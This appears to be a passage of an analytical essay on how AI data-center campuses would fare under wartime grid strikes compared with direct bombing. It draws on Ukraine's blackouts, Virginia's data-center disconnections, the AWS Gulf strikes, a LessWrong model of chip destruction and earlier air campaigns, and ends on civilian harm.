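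The largest campus needs about three and a half times as much power as the Odesa region did before the March 2024 strikes. In January 2026, when Ukraine had 11 gigawatts of generating capacity left, the campus would have needed a ninth of that capacity.

Ukraine rations power to large users separately. On February 16, 2026, most regions had rotating outages while enterprises had limits on their load, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026). A limit would suit a campus much better than a blackout, because the owner could turn off some racks and keep the rest running.

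A government could also exempt its AI campuses from rationing, but American rules currently tend to do the opposite. Michael Thomas, who runs the data firm Cleanview, notes in *Bypassing the Grid* that a 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator disconnect loads above 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress. Some developers volunteer for cuts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes deals in which a data center agrees to sharply reduce its load 1 to 5 percent of the time to get power it could not otherwise get. In a war, a government could presumably reverse such rules in a day, but priority would not help a campus whose own connection is broken.

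The owner's biggest advantage over a Ukrainian utility is money. Thomas estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or about $30 million a day per gigawatt. At Ukrainian prices, second-level shelters for ten large transformers would cost between half a day and four days of that revenue.

### From the grid to the diesel tank

A campus can have up to five sources of electricity, which differ in how much of the campus they can power and how long they last.

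| Source | What it typically carries | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Everything | As long as the grid and the connection work |
| On-site gas plant | Everything, or a large part | As long as gas arrives |
| Large batteries beside the plant | Everything, or a large part | Minutes to about two hours |
| Batteries near the computers | The computers, while another source starts | Seconds to minutes |
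| Diesel generators | Everything at many ordinary data centers, less at some AI campuses | Hours to about a week on stored fuel |

The batteries near the computers belong to an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS. When the grid voltage drops, power electronics switch the computers to the batteries almost instantly. The batteries carry the load until the voltage recovers or a diesel generator starts and takes over. NERC's *Incident Review*, a 2025 study by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes central UPS units of two to five megawatts, small ones of a few kilowatts in each rack, and a third type that uses a spinning flywheel until a diesel engine starts.

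A conventional data center can run on diesel for days. In 2022, when Europe feared winter blackouts, Equinix, the world's largest data center operator, had prepared to run on diesel for up to a week, though an executive told The Irish Times (2022) that he never expected to do so for more than a few hours, or a day at worst. A week's fuel would last longer during rolling blackouts, because the grid would still supply power for part of each day. If the grid failed for ten hours a day, as it did for the average Ukrainian household in late 2022, the fuel would last almost 17 days without a delivery.

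Diesel quantities become hard to manage at the scale of an AI campus. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a campus drawing one gigawatt would use 250,000 liters an hour, or six million a day. A week's supply would fill about 1,400 tanker trucks. Running generators during the blackouts of Ukraine's first autumn of outages, from October 10 to the end of December, would have taken about 200 million liters.

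The fuel would still have been worth buying. At $2 a liter, it would have cost $400 million, while the 35 full-power days it saved would have brought in about $1 billion. Delivering it would have been harder than paying for it, especially if the army and half the country's hospitals also needed diesel. The generators would also have run far longer than their owner had planned.

In the United States, air pollution law also limits the use of diesel generators. A site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major permit, and Epoch AI calculates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators might reach that level after running for a few hours. A government could waive the rule in an emergency, but in normal times it restricts diesel to short-term backup, so owners have little reason to install or fuel generators for longer use. Some still install many generators, and the plans for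 one large campus include 238 emergency diesel units.

In *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft says it chose the site of one of its new AI campuses for its reliable grid supply, which let it do without on-site generation and uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs, the chips that do most of the AI work. It expects power to be available 99.99 percent of the time, or all but about 53 minutes a year. In late 2022, the average Ukrainian household was without power for more than ten times that long every day.

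Microsoft's reasoning is sound in peacetime, when a rare interruption costs less than hundreds of megawatts of backup equipment that would almost never run. But its figure covers only ordinary faults, and no utility can guarantee power under missile attack. Microsoft's statement is only about the GPUs, so the site may well have backup for cooling, storage and networks. With that backup, the campus could shut down in an orderly way during a long blackout, but it could not continue training.

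### How data centers in Virginia left the grid

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in an area of Virginia full of data centers. Protective equipment disconnected the line, then automatically tried several times to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so each attempt caused another short circuit. NERC counted six short circuits in 82 seconds. None lasted more than 66 milliseconds, but each lowered the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

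The data centers' own controls, not the utility, then moved about 1,500 megawatts of load from the grid to backup power, most of it at the third dip. Many of the sites used controls that count disturbances and switch to backup power when the count reaches a limit, typically three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours, although the grid could have supplied that load almost at once.

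A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service and 2,970 megawatts of data center load switched to backup power. The sudden loss of demand made the grid voltage jump, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts and calls it the largest such event in its history. Operators cut generation and rebalanced the system within nine minutes.

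These events are encouraging for owners who worry about blackouts. Backup systems took over thousands of megawatts of load within moments, without warning, on an ordinary working day. But they had to carry it for only a few hours, and the sites were probably mostly conventional data centers, which tend to have more backup than the newest AI campuses.

They also show that a campus can end up on backup power even when its grid connection is intact. A grid under attack has many short circuits, some far from the campus. If the controls are as sensitive as those in Virginia, the campus could burn hours of backup fuel on each night of strikes. The owner can change the settings. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, says the data centers are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. Six days before the 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to start writing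 enforceable standards, but the rules on how large a voltage dip a data center must tolerate won't come until 2027.

A campus that disconnects suddenly can also harm everyone else on the grid. The 2026 event removed less than 4 percent of PJM's load. The largest campus would have been a much larger share of Ukraine's load in January 2026, and losing it suddenly might have caused a wider blackout on an already damaged grid. A grid operator might well insist that such a campus switch to its own power before the next attack.

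### Backup power in Ukraine's blackouts

Mobile phone networks offer the closest direct evidence of how backup power holds up through years of attacks. Early in the invasion, mobile service often failed when the power went out. The government then required internet providers and mobile operators to maintain service for up to 72 hours during a blackout, according to Tech.eu's *Ukraine's digital resilience is Europe's warning signal* (2026).

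Ukraine's mobile operators bought large numbers of batteries and generators. By October 2026 Kyivstar, the largest, had the equivalent of more than 265,000 standard batteries and over 10,000 generators. It had spent 5.6 billion hryvnias (about $130 million) on backup power since the invasion, more than a quarter of it in 2026. These figures come from Vesti-UA.net's comparison of the three main operators, *Сколько продержится мобильная связь без света* (2026).

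In November 2025, blackouts left nearly a third of Kyivstar's network without grid power, but only about 4 percent of its sites failed, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyivstar Warns Nearly One-Third of Network Knocked Down by Blackouts*. If the two figures cover the same sites, backup power kept almost nine in ten of the affected sites running. Two months later, in the worst of the winter, about 30 percent were again without grid power. dev.ua's *Kyivstar on the power outage of its infrastructure* (2026) reports that over 19 percent of the base stations were running on batteries or generators and nearly 12 percent were down, which means backup power kept only about three in five of the affected stations running.

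The company still had its equipment after those two months, but the outages had grown longer, the weather was colder, and the batteries had less time to recharge between cuts. Vodafone, a rival operator, rates most of its stations for up to ten hours on batteries but gets four to eight in real outages. It told dev.ua (2025) that even new batteries are empty after six to eight hours, and that the frequency of outages matters as well as their length. To speed up recharging, the Ukrainian engineer Yuriy Vykhnevych built a fast-charging power system for network sites, which he describes in *Keeping Network Sites Online During Blackouts*.

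The load on the mobile network also rises three- or fourfold in a blackout, because people whose home Wi-Fi has gone off switch to mobile data. Load might rise similarly at an AI company's campus if the company lost another campus and all the requests from its users moved over.

Official figures suggest that Ukraine has not fully met its own 72-hour rule. The digital ministry said in November 2026 that 92 percent of base stations could run for up to eight hours on batteries, and 70 percent could run for more than three days with generators. It admitted that such statistics don't always match actual conditions, and asked the public to report places where service vanishes as soon as the power fails (InternetUA's *Чи витримає мобільний зв'язок блекаути* (2026)). Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, was less optimistic in January, saying that if the whole power system collapsed, his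 company could keep 30 percent of its network running continuously, and that this share was growing (dev.ua).

A campus would have one site to refuel, while a phone company has thousands, and it could keep mechanics there day and night. But it would need far more fuel. According to hi-tech.ua's *Kyivstar installed 197 thousand batteries and 2,700 generators for base stations*, Kyivstar's stations had used a little over three million liters over a combined total of almost four million hours on backup power. A one-gigawatt campus would burn that much in about 12 hours.

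Ukraine's data centers have also had to work through the blackouts. Maksym Ageyev heads the Ukrainian cloud provider De Novo, so he has a commercial interest in praising the country's facilities. He writes in *Drone Attack on AWS Data Centers. Why Cloud Architecture Matters* (2026) that they are tested daily under harsher conditions than the big American cloud companies ever imagined.

His own company, De Novo, had its worst publicized failure on April 26, 2025, for reasons unrelated to Russia. It was replacing its UPS units and batteries, and had joined its two supply lines with a temporary cable. A switch on that cable failed to open fully, and the automatic controls treated the result as a kind of short circuit and cut the only working line. The batteries and diesel generators were in working order, but the fault kept the data center from drawing on them, so the whole site lost power for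 14 minutes.

Recovery took far longer than the outage. De Novo's cloud was working again about an hour and a half after the power returned, but some customers' most complex systems took nearly five hours, until around 1 p.m. Backup systems need more maintenance the more often a site relies on them, and the site is less protected during that maintenance.

### When the computers stop

Training a large model is one calculation spread across many thousands of chips, which lose their working memory when the power fails. The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the state of the training process, to permanent storage. After an outage, engineers restart the machines, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Thomas calls a brief interruption to training costly but recoverable, and says this is why companies accept less reliable power for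 training than for serving customers.

In a sudden outage, a campus loses the time without power, the time it takes to restart, and the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. If a campus saves a checkpoint every hour and needs two hours to restart, it would lose about two and three-quarter hours of computing to a 14-minute outage. If blackouts follow a published schedule, operators can save a checkpoint just before the cut and avoid repeating work, but they still have to restart.

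Frequent short power cuts are therefore much worse for training than one long cut of the same total length. In January 2026, parts of Ukraine, including Kyiv, lost power for 17 hours or more a day, according to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*, leaving at most seven hours with power. A campus with no backup power and a two-hour restart would get five hours of training a day if those seven hours came in one stretch, but only one hour if they came in three. A household would have seven hours of power either way, so Ukraine's outage statistics probably understate what the same blackouts would do to a campus without backup. The owner would do better to negotiate a smaller but constant supply, even if it could run only a quarter of the chips.

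Interruptions do more harm when a data center is serving users, because customers lose the product at once, but this work is easier to move, since another site with a copy of the model can answer the requests. Most of Amazon's customers recovered this way after the strikes in the Gulf. Cloud companies usually spread work over several data centers in one region, but Ageyev warns that these can still all fail together if they share one management system. Ukrainian companies increasingly keep copies with several distant providers, some of them in the European Union.

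Moving the work also requires idle chips somewhere else, and the industry has few. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that demand for AI computing outpaces supply, and that full protection means duplicating power, cooling and hardware. Few companies would leave a second gigawatt campus idle as a backup, so a company that lost a campus would have to stop less urgent work at its other sites. If it put one training run first, that run might lose little time, while the company's other research and its customers would have less computing power.

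Whether a training run can move depends partly on whether it needs one huge site. Epoch AI expected most training to stay within single campuses for about two years, though it was far from sure. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says training now needs "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that," and the company links its sites so that they can work on one model. Linked sites could make a run easier to continue after one of them loses power. They could also give it more places to fail, since a run spread over several campuses may have to stop and reorganize when any one drops out.

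The cooling also has to stop safely. An AI rack can use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary one, and liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries the heat away. If the pumps stopped while the chips kept working, the chips would overheat quickly. American Security Project warns that a cooling failure can damage or destroy hardware. Damage is less likely in a complete power cut, because the chips stop producing heat when the pumps stop. A well-designed campus also has enough backup power to keep the coolant moving while it shuts down in order. This takes a small fraction of the power needed for computing, so even a campus that can't work through a blackout should be able to protect its chips.

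### Companies that build their own plants

Many developers now plan to generate their own electricity, mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can take seven years in parts of Virginia. In mid-2026, Thomas counted 59 American data centers that together planned about 90 gigawatts of on-site generation. Only about 2 gigawatts were operating, and three-quarters of that belonged to Elon Musk's xAI.

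Other counts of the plans are larger. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports 114 gigawatts worldwide, and Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) cites a count by the research group Global Energy Monitor of 189 gigawatts in the United States alone. Jenny Martos, who wrote the group's report, says it is nearly impossible to tell which proposals are realistic. Counts of existing capacity agree much better, since Bloomberg also reports 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power in operation.

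Thomas expects 5 to 13 gigawatts of on-site power by the end of 2027, depending on delays. Epoch AI thinks American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by then, so on-site plants could cover between a sixth and two-thirds of the total. Most AI computing today depends on the grid.

These plants differ from the ones Russia destroyed. A big Ukrainian thermal station has a few large units in one turbine hall, while data center developers mostly buy small generators because they can get them sooner. One planned campus will have 620 gas engines of about 4 megawatts each. Developers typically install at least one more unit than they need, so the plant can still meet demand if one fails. Some of the engines can start in under ten seconds and without outside power.

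Small machines are also quicker to replace. GE Vernova says it can install its 35-megawatt trailer-mounted turbine in 14 days, and about 30 of those would supply a gigawatt. An owner who would have to wait years for a large transformer might truck in turbines instead, if the site had enough gas. Finding 30 would be hard in the current market. Crusoe, the developer of a large campus for OpenAI, had "bought all the turbines we can get" and still had chips without power, so it ordered more from a company that had never sold a generator. A government could commandeer turbines meant for other buyers, an option a Ukrainian utility doesn't have when it orders from an American factory.

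Many developers use the on-site plant to run the campus until the grid connection is ready, then keep it as backup. This arrangement protects best against a grid strike because it eventually gives the campus two full supplies that don't depend on the same substations. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that combinations of grid and on-site power are becoming more common, but that the largest proposals are still for campuses entirely off the grid. Attacks like Russia's on Ukraine's substations wouldn't directly cut power to an off-grid campus, but it would have no grid supply to fall back on if its own plant failed.

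Politics has also increased interest in private power. According to EPA (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026, to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centers need, and President Trump extended it in July to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers. The companies also agreed to pay for new power lines and other upgrades their sites require.

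The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) is about who pays for power, and a company can keep it while still depending on the grid. The company can buy electricity from a new plant far away, and that electricity reaches the campus through the same substations as everyone else's. *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reports that some energy market experts doubt the pledge will protect ordinary customers from higher bills. The money for upgrades could make a campus somewhat safer if it paid for a second line or another transformer, but the pledge asks companies to fund only the upgrades needed to serve them.

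In one clause, the companies promise to make their backup generation available to the grid in times of scarcity, "whenever possible". In a long national shortage like Ukraine's, a campus that kept this promise would use up its fuel and wear out its generators to supply its neighbors, though "whenever possible" leaves it plenty of room to refuse.

### What an on-site plant leaves exposed

A campus that runs on its own gas plant depends on a pipeline instead of power lines. According to S&P Global, more than 80 percent of the on-site generation that developers have announced in North America would run on natural gas, and many projects need new or larger pipelines. Fuel cells, which some developers have chosen because they pollute less, generally use gas too. A site can keep a few days of diesel in tanks, but storing enough gas to generate a gigawatt is much harder, so an interruption in the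 gas supply would quickly stop the plant unless it could burn a second fuel.

Pipelines are mostly underground and have fewer exposed parts than a transmission line, but gas fields and processing plants are on the surface. An attack on the scale of Russia's strikes on Ukrainian gas production in October 2025 would harm many people besides the owner of one campus. Gas supply can also fail without a war. One American state blocked the pipeline for a planned 2.45-gigawatt plant, and Thomas thinks the campus will probably miss its 2027 target as a result.

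On-site plants also need batteries during normal operation, because a training run's power draw can jump or drop faster than any gas engine can adjust, and the batteries absorb the difference. One 350-megawatt plant planned for Meta will have batteries that could supply its full output for almost two hours. A planned 4-gigawatt project has more storage, but at full output it would last only about 15 minutes. These batteries give operators time to start more engines or save a checkpoint, but they would not carry a campus through a blackout.

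The campus needs transformers whatever its source of power. Those that connect small engines to the server halls are mostly much smaller than the autotransformers on Ukraine's grid, and an owner who buys many of one model can keep spares cheaply. The large ones at the grid connection are harder to replace. If a campus draws 1.2 gigawatts through transformers that can each carry 300 megawatts, it needs four, and a fifth would let it lose one without losing any computing. The fifth transformer would cost very little next to $30 million a day, but the owner has to order it years before an attack.

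The plant's main weaknesses are still its size and location. Its hundreds of engines, with their exhaust stacks and cooling equipment, are spread over a large open area and are too big to shelter, like DTEK's power stations. Having many small units limits the damage from a single hit, but the units stand close together and share gas pipes, controls and switchgear.

On-site generators also stand next to the server halls. To cut power to a campus that generates its own, an attacker would have to stop its gas supply or bomb the campus grounds, and the bombing would be hard to present as anything milder than an attack on the data center.

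## Cutting the power compared with striking the buildings

To stop a campus that depends on the grid, an attacker can hit its electricity supply or the campus itself. Cutting the supply usually stops computing for days or weeks, and the attacker has to strike again after each repair. Bombing the server halls destroys chips and data, which can take months or years to replace. But a grid strike can do almost as much harm if the owner has no spare transformer and no other route for power.

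| | Grid strike | Direct strike |
|---|---|---|
| How long computing stops | Hours to weeks with a spare or another route, possibly years without | Probably months to years in the damaged halls |
| Can the owner reverse it? | Mostly, by restoring the supply | Only by buying new chips and rebuilding |
| Need for repetition | High, because each repair ends the effect | Lower, though new chips keep arriving |
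| What survives | Chips, buildings and stored data | Whatever blast, fire and water miss, and any data copied elsewhere |

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a campus draws one gigawatt at full power, with 40 percent coming from an on-site gas plant and the rest from the grid. It has no other backup, and its computing falls in proportion to its power. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

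The loss from a grid outage is the share of power that comes from the grid times the length of the outage. A campus that gets 60 percent of its power from the grid loses 0.6 × 10, or six, full-power days in a ten-day outage. If the attacker causes one such outage every 30 days, the campus loses 20 percent of its output, and work that would have taken a year takes 15 months.

A delay of three months could matter in a close race, but to cause it the attacker would need about a dozen successful attacks a year against an owner who expected them. However often the attacker cuts off the grid, the gas plant keeps the campus at 40 percent of its output as long as gas arrives.

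If the strike destroys the transformers at the grid connection, there is no spare or other route for power, and new transformers take 24 months to arrive, the owner loses 0.6 × 24, or 14.4, months of full output. During those two years, the owner can compute no more than if bombs had destroyed 60 percent of the chips.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Output lost |
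|---|---|
| No spare, no other route, 24-month wait | 14.4 months |
| The wait is 48 months | 28.8 months |
| The on-site plant supplies 80 percent | 4.8 months |
| The owner adds two 35-megawatt turbines a month | About 2.7 months |
| A spare transformer is running after two months | 1.2 months |

The loss depends mostly on whether the owner has a spare or another route for power. Doubling the on-site supply cuts the loss to a third, but a spare that takes two months to install cuts it to a twelfth.

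The 14.4-month estimate also depends on the owner adding no generation for two years, which seems unlikely for a company losing about $18 million a day. Replacing the missing 600 megawatts would take 18 trailer-mounted turbines. If the owner installed two a month and had enough gas, all 18 would be running after nine months, and the shortfall over that period would average half its initial level.

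The harm from a direct strike can also be measured in full-power days lost. If bombs destroy a quarter of the chips and all the replacements arrive a year later, the campus loses a quarter of a year's output, or about 90 full-power days. An attacker would need to cause 15 of the ten-day outages to do equal harm. That would take many more than 15 weapons if they did no better than Russia's in the first winter, when about one in five hit.

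### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran attacked data center buildings directly. On the afternoon of March 1, 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, a fire broke out at one of Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates. In its public incident log, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), at first said only that "objects" had struck the site. Firefighters shut off both the outside supply and the generators while they fought the fire, so the site could not use its backup power, however much fuel it had. Hours later, Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

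AWS divides its UAE region into three availability zones, groups of data centers that it designs to fail independently. For about 17 hours the separation mostly worked, and customers who ran copies of their software in several zones noticed little. Then a second zone lost power. The region's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone, but with two down it began to fail at a high rate. Customers could no longer start new virtual machines anywhere in the region. A zone in Bahrain lost power at about the same time.

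Late on March 2, Amazon first confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In Bahrain, a drone that landed nearby had caused the damage. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery and water damage from firefighting. The Modern War Institute reports that the affected customers included banks and payment platforms, and that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai a month later.

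Amazon's estimate of the repair time kept growing. On the first day it expected to restore service in several hours, and on the second in at least a day. By April 30 it expected to need several months, and its status page listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, Amazon said it could not restore the data and other resources that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones.

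Bahrain's cloud region stayed in service after it lost one zone in March, and became unavailable only after a second was disrupted in April. Direct strikes may therefore also need to be repeated if the owner has spread the work over several sites. Most customers used the weeks between the two failures to leave.

*Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), a news agency report carried by Geo News, describes the sites themselves as impossible to restart. In its own notices, Amazon gives up only on the data and resources that existed solely at those sites. It says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and will report again on Bahrain in early 2027. In mid-November, AWS still listed its main computing and storage services in the UAE as disrupted.

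The length of Amazon's delay is only a rough guide to how long an AI campus would take to recover. Some of the delay was probably deliberate, because Amazon had good reason not to rush expensive equipment into a war zone. Amazon has not published how many servers it lost. Its sites also ran an ordinary cloud service, whereas an AI campus packs far more power and expensive hardware into each hall.

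The damage was probably minor for Amazon as a whole. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, or about $600 million a day. At that rate, the $6 billion campus it had recently announced in Louisiana equals about ten days of spending. To slow a company like this, an attacker has to destroy capacity faster than the company adds it, and the damage to a few buildings in the Gulf fell far short of that.

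### What the owner still has afterward

A grid strike would have left the Gulf customers' data on its disks, readable when the power returned. A direct strike can also destroy months of AI training if the company keeps its training checkpoints only on the campus. If it regularly copies them to another region, it would lose perhaps a few hours or days of work. Copying a checkpoint costs little compared with training the model, so a direct strike should destroy a whole training run only if the owner has carelessly failed to make copies.

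The chips matter more because they are expensive and scarce. They survive a grid strike, and the owner can move them if the outage looks likely to last. At 100 kilowatts per rack, the 600 megawatts missing in the example would power about 6,000 racks. Moving that many is a large job, but trucks can carry them, and each rack is far lighter than a large transformer.

Finding somewhere with enough power and liquid cooling is harder. If the owner had all 6,000 racks running elsewhere after six months, it would lose 3.6 months of output instead of 14.4. But companies already wait years for grid connections, and putting the racks in a hall built for new chips would displace those chips, which would shift part of the loss to another project.

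Chips also age while they sit idle, so the owner cannot recover the lost computing when power returns. If the chips have a useful life of five years, the 14.4 months lost in the example amount to 24 percent of the computing the campus would have done with them.

If a direct strike destroys a data center's chips, an owner who buys new ones two years later will get faster chips and might end up with more computing capacity than before. An owner who loses only power keeps the old chips and perhaps has less reason to replace them. This doesn't make bombing gentler than cutting the power, but the surviving chips are worth less the longer the outage lasts.

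### A model of destroyed computing capacity

The LessWrong model of strikes on AI chips, published in 2026, measures progress by effective computing, the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A new algorithm that gets the same result from half the calculation doubles effective computing.

The author sets the amount of effective computing that superintelligence would require. The model forecasts how many chips the United States and China will have over time, and how quickly those chips will help researchers discover better algorithms. A strike removes some of one country's chips from the forecast, and the delay is the extra time that country then needs to reach the required amount.

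The paper models strikes on existing chips, which have little effect, and strikes on the few factories that make and package advanced chips. Striking the factories causes a delay almost ten times as long at most, but only if the attack comes early. By the time AI is powerful enough to alarm a rival, the country building it has already installed most of the chips it needs.

Attacking both the data centers and the factories works better late in the race, because a country that has lost its existing chips needs new ones more. The most damaging scenario adds strikes that destroy 90 percent of new computing capacity every month. Yet no scenario delays superintelligence by more than three years if the attack comes in the last year before a country would have built it. In the model, AI is by then improving algorithms so quickly that the defender can reach superintelligence with far fewer chips.

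The several dozen targets would be spread across data centers and the chip supply chain, and the author warns that a single target may take several hits.

The defender can also pool its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives 90 percent of them, and of all new ones, to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined strike on data centers and factories. After some of the lighter strikes, the leading company makes faster progress than it would have without an attack.

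Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's AI chips before the attack, which is another invented number. Pooling gives it 90 percent of the chips that are left. The attacker would have to destroy more than 72 percent of all the AI chips in the country to leave the company with fewer than it started with.

Pooling the chips would be harder in practice, because a government would have to quickly seize them from many sites and from companies that use them for other things. The model also assumes that the defender keeps building new data centers on schedule. Its author concedes that investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure buildings that a foreign state had threatened to bomb, although a government could do so instead.

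The three-year limit is less certain than it sounds because it depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve its own algorithms. If that improvement is slower than forecast, missing chips would hold a country back for longer. The finding that chips are easy to replace is more certain because it depends mainly on how quickly companies are already adding them.

### What a model of power cuts would have to add

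The model leaves out power cuts. To include them, it would need to track how much electricity each campus receives each month and switch the campus's chips back on when the supply returns. One-time strikes on the grid would then have even less effect than one-time strikes on chips, unless replacement transformers took longer to arrive than replacement chips.

A comparison of the two kinds of attack would also have to treat electricity as a limit on growth. New chips can make up for lost ones only if there is power to run them, and every transformer used to replace a destroyed one may delay another site. If power is scarcer than chips, a long campaign against the grid might slow a country more than the loss at the attacked campuses would suggest. This is the best case for grid strikes, and it depends on an attacker who can keep them up for years.

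The defender's responses would have the opposite effect, and a grid version would have to include them: on-site plants, spares, priority for AI in rationing, and pooling. If every campus in the country resembled the one in the example and lost its grid supply at once, 40 percent of the country's AI chips would still be running. If the leading company began with a quarter of the total and received 90 percent of the chips still running, it would have 36 percent of the original total, more than before the attack.

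Progress also doesn't fall in proportion to computing. In the LessWrong model, losing a given number of chips slows progress more when few are left. As a rough illustration, if research speed rose with the square root of computing, a company with 40 percent of its computing left would work at 63 percent of its former speed, and one with 10 percent would work at 32 percent. If the company had no other campus, the 24-month outage would then delay its research by just under nine months instead of 14.4. If the campus provided only a quarter of its computing, the delay would be about two months.

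The square root is a guess, and an urgent training run that needed that campus would be set back more than the company's research as a whole. But under any rule of this kind, a defender does better if it keeps a good part of its power. Campuses with their own generation tend to do so after grid strikes, so adapting the model to grid strikes would probably produce shorter delays than the original, unless electricity was the main limit on new computing.

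### Earlier air campaigns against electricity

The idea of winning by turning off the enemy's power is much older than AI. *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994) reviewed American plans and campaigns from the 1930s to the 1991 Gulf War. Griffith, a US Air Force officer, concluded that the air force had kept choosing power plants because they were easy to damage, without asking what the damage would achieve.

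Planners had hoped to break civilian morale, pressure leaders, hamper armies in the field or slow war production. Griffith judged that only slowing production was a sound reason, and only in a long war against a country that made its own weapons and got no outside help.

In four days in June 1952, American aircraft destroyed 11 of 13 generating facilities and eliminated about 90 percent of North Korea's power. The blackout lasted two weeks. In Manchuria, which imported some of that electricity, 30 of 51 important industries missed their production targets for the year. North Korean factories staggered their shifts and bought small generators. The war went on for another year, with communist forces supplied largely from the Soviet Union and China.

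American bombing in 1967 destroyed 85 percent of North Vietnam's generating capacity. Industrial output fell, but about 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations supplied the government's most important users. After further attacks in 1972, the US Air Force concluded in its own survey that the little power left had probably gone to priority users, including the more important industrial sites.

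The Gulf War did still more damage, cutting Iraq's generating capacity from 9,500 megawatts to less than 300. Iraqi forces shot Griffith down in January 1991 and held him in Baghdad for six weeks. Most of the places where they held him had no electricity, but two intelligence buildings did, and one of them had a working elevator. This is weak evidence about the whole country, but it is consistent with what he found about North Vietnam.

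So priority users mostly kept their power while ordinary industry lost output. Their experience is a poor guide for an AI campus, even one its government considers vital, because they needed little electricity. Griffith put the American military's share of national consumption at about 1.3 percent, which works out at roughly 4 gigawatts on average. A single one-gigawatt campus would draw a quarter of that.

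North Vietnam's entire grid could generate 115 megawatts before the last attacks of 1972 and 29 afterward. Those 29 megawatts helped keep offices, embassies and selected factories running, but they would supply only about 3 percent of a one-gigawatt campus. The biggest emergency generators Griffith describes produced 1.5 megawatts each, so the campus would need nearly 700 of them. All the power left in Iraq would have run less than a third of the campus.

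An AI campus would have the same priority for electricity as a military headquarters but use as much of it as heavy industry. If the grid collapsed as Iraq's did, that priority could not keep the campus at full power from the grid. Priority would matter a great deal in a partial shortage, because a government could free up a gigawatt by cutting off other users. Germany and Japan both set up ministries in 1939 to decide who got electricity. Japan later banned decorative lighting, prohibited the use of elevators in buildings of fewer than five floors, and imposed "electric holidays" on some industries.

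Griffith also criticized planners for assuming that the enemy would not react. The 14.4-month loss in the example rests on the same assumption. His cases suggest that owners and governments would start looking for substitutes within days, and that some of these would surprise the attacker.

Griffith's conclusion doesn't rule out attacking an AI project's power supply. Training a model is a form of production, and production did fall when the power failed. But his conclusion depended on a long war against a country without outside help, and a state that wants a brief act of sabotage isn't planning one. Outside help is also easier to get for computing than it was for weapons. North Vietnam replaced its lost output with about $1.6 billion in Soviet and Chinese aid, which had to come by ship and rail. An AI company could rent chips in another country over existing cables, if someone there had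 chips to spare.

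## Civilian harm, legality and retaliation

Cutting the power to a data center leaves its chips intact but can still kill civilians, a risk that people who prefer it to bombing tend to overlook. The risk depends mostly on who else uses the equipment that is attacked. Russia hit equipment that served whole cities, and residents lost heat, water and medical care as well as lighting.

### Who lost what in Ukraine

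The strikes of the first winter killed at least 116 civilians and injured 379, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Energy Infrastructure* (2024). The nine waves of spring and summer 2024 killed at least 18 more and injured 84 close to the impact sites. Far more people suffered from the outages that followed the strikes.

Nearly 95 percent of Kyiv's three million residents get their heat from central plants. Electric pumps push the hot water up through the apartment blocks, so a home can go cold if a missile hits the heating plant or the pumps lose power. Russia carried out at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating facilities between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the United Nations' *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026). About 46 percent of Kyiv's housing stock, or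 5,635 buildings, had no heating after one overnight attack in January 2026, the Kyiv Independent's *Russia targets nuclear power plant substations, thousands in Kyiv without power, water* reported. Many people lived without heat or hot water for weeks while temperatures fell below −20°C, according to the United Nations' *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026).

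Tall buildings need electric pumps to get water to their upper floors, so those floors lose water as soon as the power fails. In hard frost, standing water can freeze and burst the pipes, so a fairly short power cut can leave a building without water long after the power returns. Most sewage systems in Ukraine aren't prepared for a blackout of more than three days.

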